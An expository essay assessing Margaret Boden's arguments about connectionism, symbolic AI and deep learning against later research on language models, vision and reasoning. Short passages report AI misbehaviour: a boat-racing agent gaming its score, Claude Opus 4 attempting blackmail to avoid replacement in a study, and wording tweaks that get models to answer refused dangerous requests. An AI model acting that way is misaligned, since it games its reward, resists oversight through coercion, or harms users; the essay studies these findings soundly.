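Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a rule can describe behaviour without being written down anywhere in the system that produces it. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, not from a stored plan of hexagons. Boden concluded that the model showed that children need not have innate linguistic rules to learn the past tense, but did not show that they lack such rules. This seems right, since children may learn it in a different way from the model.

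Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Alan Prince, a linguist, doubted that the model was even a good candidate. The network's errors began when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland justified the jump by assuming that children first learn a few common verbs, mostly irregular, and then a flood of regular ones, an assumption Boden repeats. But Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), checked records of four children's speech and found that the share of regular verbs stayed near 50% throughout. The evidence from plurals is clearer still. English plurals are overwhelmingly regular from the start, so a sudden change can't explain a child's errors, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots".

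They also pointed out that the network would learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as to copy them, although no human language forms words this way. Because its only input was sound, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

These objections damage the model more than they damage connectionism. In a letter later that year, Pinker and Prince denied having claimed that networks of this type could never learn the past tense. They were asking whether people learn it that way. Later networks also did better. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a modern network learned its training verbs almost perfectly and gave the right past tense for nearly all new regular verbs. That answers the complaint about "membled", but it doesn't show that children learn as the network did. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it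 unclear who had won the debate, but they thought the model had changed the study of language by making researchers pay more attention to the statistics of what people hear.

### Thoughts with parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a case against connectionism that didn't depend on the faults of any one model. They began with the fact that people can understand indefinitely many sentences, including new ones such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". A finite mind can manage this if it builds thoughts out of reusable parts. Connectionists could answer that people's abilities are limited, and Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved".

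Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore relied mainly on an argument that needs no assumption about infinite abilities. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This would be strange if people learned sentences from a phrase book, because they could memorise any line without the others. We would expect it if both sentences have the same parts in different positions. The same holds for thoughts, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts too, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.

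They argued that networks lack this structure. A network might represent the first sentence with one unit for John as the lover, another for loving and a third for the girl as the one loved. Nothing connects the unit for John as the lover with a unit for John as the one loved, so the network could represent the first sentence without being able to represent the second. A designer could build a network that keeps track of the parts, but they held that it would then only be a way of running a symbolic system, and the symbols would account for all the psychology.

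Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. They accepted that connectionism was a theory of implementation but denied that this made it irrelevant. Symbols also make the ability easy to explain without guaranteeing it, since someone could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn had identified a real gap in the PDP networks of the 1980s, much the same one that Boden complained about when she discussed hierarchy.

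### Why she wanted hybrids

Boden resolved the dispute by arguing that human minds are both sequential and parallel. People recognise a face all at once but work through a tax return one step at a time. She concluded that human-level AI would have to be a hybrid of symbolic and neural-network processing.

Boden's conclusion doesn't quite follow, given her own idea of virtual machines. If a sequential computer can run a parallel network, a parallel network might also run a sequential, symbol-using virtual machine, and engineers would then not need to build the symbolic part separately. Her argument better supports a claim about what a human-level system must be able to do than a claim about how to build one.

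Boden illustrated the combination with a theory of action by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, whose 1986 paper she cites. In their theory, people store familiar actions, such as filling a kettle or adding sugar, as schemas. The sight of a kettle or the end of the previous step excites some schemas, which inhibit their rivals until one is strong enough to take control. This automatic competition is rather like a network settling. A separate supervisory system handles planning, unfamiliar or dangerous tasks, and the correction of mistakes. It works by strengthening or weakening the schemas, which carry out the actions.

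The theory explains why people make certain slips. Someone who has given up sugar may still put it in their tea while talking to a friend, because the old habit is strong and the supervisory system is busy with the conversation. The theory also fits some effects of frontal lobe damage. Some patients use whatever object is in front of them, even putting a second pair of glasses on over the first, as if the automatic system were working without supervision. In the hybrid version, a network models the automatic competition, and symbolic processing models deliberate control.

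Even routine action has a hierarchy, since making tea includes adding sugar, which includes picking up a spoon. In 2004 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut trained a network to make simulated tea and coffee without giving it any schemas. When they disturbed its internal activity slightly, it made slips like those of distracted people. Larger disturbances produced errors like those of some brain-damaged patients. This suggests that networks can handle more hierarchy than Boden allowed, at least in well-practised tasks. But their network modelled only the automatic side of the theory. It had no supervisory system, so it did not model how someone who has given up sugar remembers not to add it.

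## Why she thought deep learning falls short of general intelligence

The networks of the 1980s usually had only one or two hidden layers. Deep learning uses many more, and each layer finds patterns in the output of the one below. In her interview with Oxford University Press, Boden gave the example of a network processing a picture. The lowest layer detects contrasts between light and dark, and the next finds lines and blobs among those contrasts. Later layers find corners, then simple shapes, and the highest ones find whole objects. She added that the theory was over twenty years old but had become practical only when computers gained enough speed and storage.

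Training, usually by backpropagation, adjusts a deep network's weights until its middle layers find useful patterns, such as corners. Boden said that the system isn't told what patterns to look for. This is right about the middle layers, but many deep networks are given the correct answers during training. AlexNet, the 2012 network that won over most computer vision researchers, learned from 1.2 million images that people had sorted into 1,000 categories.

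### Cats and Atari games

One of Boden's main examples was a network that learned without labels. A team at Google took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and used 1,000 computers for three days to train a network with a billion connections. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team trained each stage of the network to reconstruct its own input while keeping few units active. Afterwards one unit responded strongly to cats' faces, although nobody had labelled any of the images as showing a cat.

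The team tested the unit on 10,000 pictures of cats' faces and 18,409 other pictures. It was right 74.8% of the time, a modest improvement on the 64.8% that a program would score by always answering "no cat". The team needed labelled pictures to identify the cat unit and set its threshold. A similar unit for human faces was right 81.7% of the time. When the team removed every training image in which a standard detector found a face, the best unit scored only 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos.

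Boden's other example was DQN, a program from DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari video games. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score. Each output unit stood for an action, such as moving left, and estimated how many points the program would eventually earn by taking it.

DQN improved these estimates by comparing them with what happened next. Suppose it estimates that moving left will earn 10 points in total. It moves left, scores 1 point, and estimates that the best action from the new position will earn 12. It counts later points at 99% of their value, so its better estimate for the first move is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. Backpropagation then changes the weights to bring the 10 closer to 12.88. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

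In their 2015 paper in *Nature*, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported that DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, with scores measured from a baseline of random play. On Breakout it scored about thirteen times as much as the tester. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points, it scored nothing. The team used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each, so no single network could play all 49.

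Boden thought that journalists, and some AI professionals who should have known better, overstated the importance of results like these. Some of her objections were descriptions of the systems of the day and others were forecasts. The descriptions have generally proved more accurate.

### Logical reasoning

In the Oxford interview, Boden said that no one had the "remotest idea" how deep learning could do logical reasoning. She concluded that its practical uses would be much narrower than some people imagined. Her remark about reasoning was roughly fair in 2016, and it did not rule out that networks could someday reason, but her forecast about practical uses was wrong.

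The change came through language models, deep networks that learn to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Researchers trained them to write out intermediate steps before answering, and rewarded them when the final answer was right. Each step a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so a network that does limited computation for each word can work through a long argument, as a person can with pencil and paper.

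By 2026 such models were proving new theorems. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A straightforward method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and a standard hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) brought it down to 1.9992 and refuted a similar hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened. The gain in speed is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even if it had no other overhead. But theorists had used the hypothesis to argue that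 many other problems were hard.

In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results that another internal model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. Lean, a proof-checking program, checked the proofs, according to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026). These results make it hard to maintain that deep learning cannot produce valid reasoning, though one can still doubt that a model reasons as people do.

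Language models also make some of the same logical mistakes as people. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that both let what they know about the world affect whether they judge an argument valid. For example, many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since grass also needs water but isn't a flower. This is a defect for technological AI but mildly encouraging for psychological AI.

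### Space and occlusion

On vision, Boden objected that the cat unit responded only to cats seen from the front. If YouTube had contained many cats in profile, a profile unit might have emerged too, but the network would not have linked the two as views of the same thing. She said that deep learning systems in general had no functional grasp of three-dimensional space or of occlusion, where one object hides part of another.

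The Google paper gives only limited support for this. Le and colleagues did not report testing the cat unit on turned heads, but they tested the human-face unit on ten sequences of faces rotating in depth and found that it kept responding fairly well. This counts slightly against Boden's example but doesn't settle her larger point, because a unit can respond to several views of a face without representing the shape that connects them.

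In 2020 Ben Mildenhall and colleagues showed one way for a network to represent that shape. They trained it on photographs of a single scene taken from known positions. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network estimates the colour and density at that point. To draw the scene from a new angle, a program follows a line out from each pixel and adds up the colours along it. If the first point blocks 80% of the light, everything behind it can contribute only 20% of the pixel's colour, so near objects hide far ones. The method handles occlusion, but the researchers wrote the formula for it, and the network learned only the contents of one scene.

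Networks can also learn something about hidden objects from video alone. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta studied V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. Using a method from research on infants, they showed the network pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, an object might pass behind a screen and be gone when the screen drops. If the network has learned that hidden objects persist, its predictions should be further off for the impossible clip. This happened about 98% of the time on one set of pairs, but only 62% on a harder set, where guessing would give 50%.

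Systems that answer questions about what they see have done worse on spatial questions. In late 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues asked models over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two objects were. People averaged 79% and the best model about 45%. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the gap doesn't show how current models perform, but models at the time could already write fluent prose and working code. Griffiths and colleagues describe related faults in image generators, which could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square but sometimes gave a property to the wrong object or made mistakes when a request combined many properties.

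Boden was therefore right to single out the handling of space as a weakness, but too quick to attribute it to deep learning in general. V-JEPA learned about occlusion from the same kind of material that the cat unit was trained on, but with moving images and a different training task.

### Language

In her 2018 interview with the British Academy Review, Boden said that programs "don't understand language at all". This was a reasonable judgment of the programs that wrote football reports using canned phrases and word statistics. Today's language models also learn from the statistics of text, and people dispute whether they learn anything more.

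Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a well-known argument in 2020 that supports Boden's view. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and eventually learns to predict the replies well enough to pose as one of the islanders. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

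The argument is weaker against systems that learn from images and sound as well as text. Even with text alone, the octopus would not obviously fail, because a large enough record of human conversation contains a lot about bears and sticks. The octopus would still lack any direct connection between words and things, and whether understanding requires one is a philosophical question that test scores will not settle.

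Boden's narrower claim, that programs only track which words go together, is easier to test. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words. If a network gave each word a vector (a list of numbers) and just added the vectors, it would represent both sentences identically.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks instead combine each word with its role in the sentence. They used a method that co-author Paul Smolensky had proposed in 1990, which multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector. If cats and the role of chaser are both (1, 0), and dogs and the role of chased are both (0, 1), then cats as chaser is (1, 0, 0, 0) and dogs as chased is (0, 0, 0, 1). Adding these gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "cats chase dogs". The same method gives (0, 1, 1, 0) for "dogs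 chase cats", so the two sentences are now distinct.

The researchers built a model that used only this sort of formula, with an extra step to stretch and rotate the result, and trained it to imitate a network's internal vectors. When they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's, the network's behaviour changed little. They found such structure in seven large language models and could also edit it. After a model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

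In the example with cats and dogs, each of the four numbers stands for one word in one role, which is the arrangement Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The formula still predicted how the network would represent sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would have been impossible if the network had used an unrelated code for each pair of word and role.

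There is other evidence that language models have learned more than common groupings of words. Griffiths and colleagues review work which found that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which switching off units that respond to several human languages did disproportionate damage to performance. If a model only stored which words go together, one would expect most of its abilities to be tied to particular languages.

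Language models are still sensitive to features of wording that a person would ignore. Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone could lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Models also train on trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that amount have been much less impressive. So language models are evidence against Boden's claim about word clusters, but they are not yet a good theory of how a child learns to speak.

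### Relevance and common sense

Boden's complaint that programs lack a sense of what is relevant was originally about rules, but she did not think deep learning had removed the problem. The transformer, the design behind current language models, uses a method called attention to deal with relevance without a list of relevant facts. For example, to process "it" in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," the network calculates a score for each earlier word and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If we ignore the other words, a score of 2 for "trophy" and 0 for "suitcase" gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The network then mixes information from the two words in those proportions. It learns from examples how to calculate the scores, and it repeats the calculation many times in each layer.

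In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this in 2011 as a test of common sense, because grammar alone doesn't give the answer. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large collection of such puzzles, on which people score about 94%.

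Language models had more trouble ignoring irrelevant information. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by about 65% for the worst-affected model and about 17.5% for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in steps. Boden's blackberry problem is the reverse, because the reader has to supply an unstated relevant fact. The smaller drop for o1-preview suggests that the weakness was not inherent in deep learning.

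Results on famous puzzles need careful interpretation, because a model may have been trained on them. A model that gives Boden's answer about the blackberries may have inferred what young people do on trips to the countryside, or it may have been trained on her book. Griffiths and colleagues want tests that differ enough from the training data to distinguish these possibilities, and that compare people and machines on fairly equal terms. Even good results on such tests would not show how well a model picks out the one relevant fact during a long task in a real office, where nobody has arranged the facts into a puzzle.

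### Motivation and emotion

Engineers have given less attention to motives than to Boden's other requirements for general intelligence. DQN fits her remark that machines don't want anything and do what they are designed to do. Its programmers gave it a single aim, the score, so it never has to choose between aims.

In the same answer to the British Academy Review, she added that machines might solve the problems we give them in ways "which don't suit us". A system can cause this sort of trouble without having wants of its own. OpenAI researchers had already seen an example in 2016, when they trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

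Language models that act as agents are harder to classify. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Still, Boden's account of anxiety is functional, so the model's lack of feelings is not enough reason to dismiss the behaviour.

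Such a model may still not meet her requirement. Sloman's simulated nursemaid has several continuing concerns, any of which can interrupt what she is doing. An agent built on a language model usually gets its goal from a user and stops when the task is done. It can weigh one instruction against another, but few developers have tried to give it lasting needs that compete for its attention, and there are safety reasons not to.

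### Are current systems hybrids?

Boden argued in 2016 that human-level AI would have to combine symbolic and neural-network processing. AlphaGo, a deep learning program she called outstanding, already combined them when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It used one deep network, in effect a learned heuristic, to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, while a search program explored the possible sequences.

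Many later systems follow the same plan. A language model can multiply two long numbers by writing a short program for an ordinary computer to run, which avoids answers like "very probably 4". AlphaProof, which works with Lean, is another example. Taken as whole systems, these are hybrids in Boden's sense, and they do well at precise inference, where she expected networks to need help. However, the network may do all the reasoning itself and use Lean only to check the finished proof, which gives people a reason to trust the result.

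There is also evidence that networks develop symbolic processing internally. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Meta's language model Llama3-70B continues abstract patterns. In the sequence "cup tree cup, pen road pen, lamp fish", for example, the next word should be "lamp", because each group has the form ABA. They found three steps, each carried out by different attention heads, the small units that calculate attention. Heads in the early layers turn the words into variables, so "lamp" becomes A and "fish" becomes B. Heads in the middle layers work out that the next variable is A. Heads in the later layers look up which word A stands for and produce "lamp".

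A follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), describes networks trained from scratch on similar puzzles. When the puzzles used few words and few rules, the networks first solved them with simple statistics, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Whether these mechanisms emerged did not depend on biases built into the network's design. This complicates Boden's contrast between statistics and understanding, since the same network, trained on the same task, moved from a purely statistical method to a more abstract one.

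These findings support the idea that a parallel network can run a symbol-using virtual machine. They therefore support Boden's claim that general intelligence needs both kinds of processing, and count against the idea that engineers must build the symbolic part separately. However, the match with symbols is only approximate. McCoy and colleagues showed that replacing a network's vectors with a symbolic formula changed its behaviour little, but they did not show that the network follows the formula exactly. Griffiths and colleagues think the truth probably lies between networks that simply implement symbols and networks that make symbols unnecessary.

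They also point out that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as human language and computer code. In 2024, for example, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess transformer that chose moves without search and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. It had learned from about 15 billion judgements of positions and moves, all produced by Stockfish, a program that does search.
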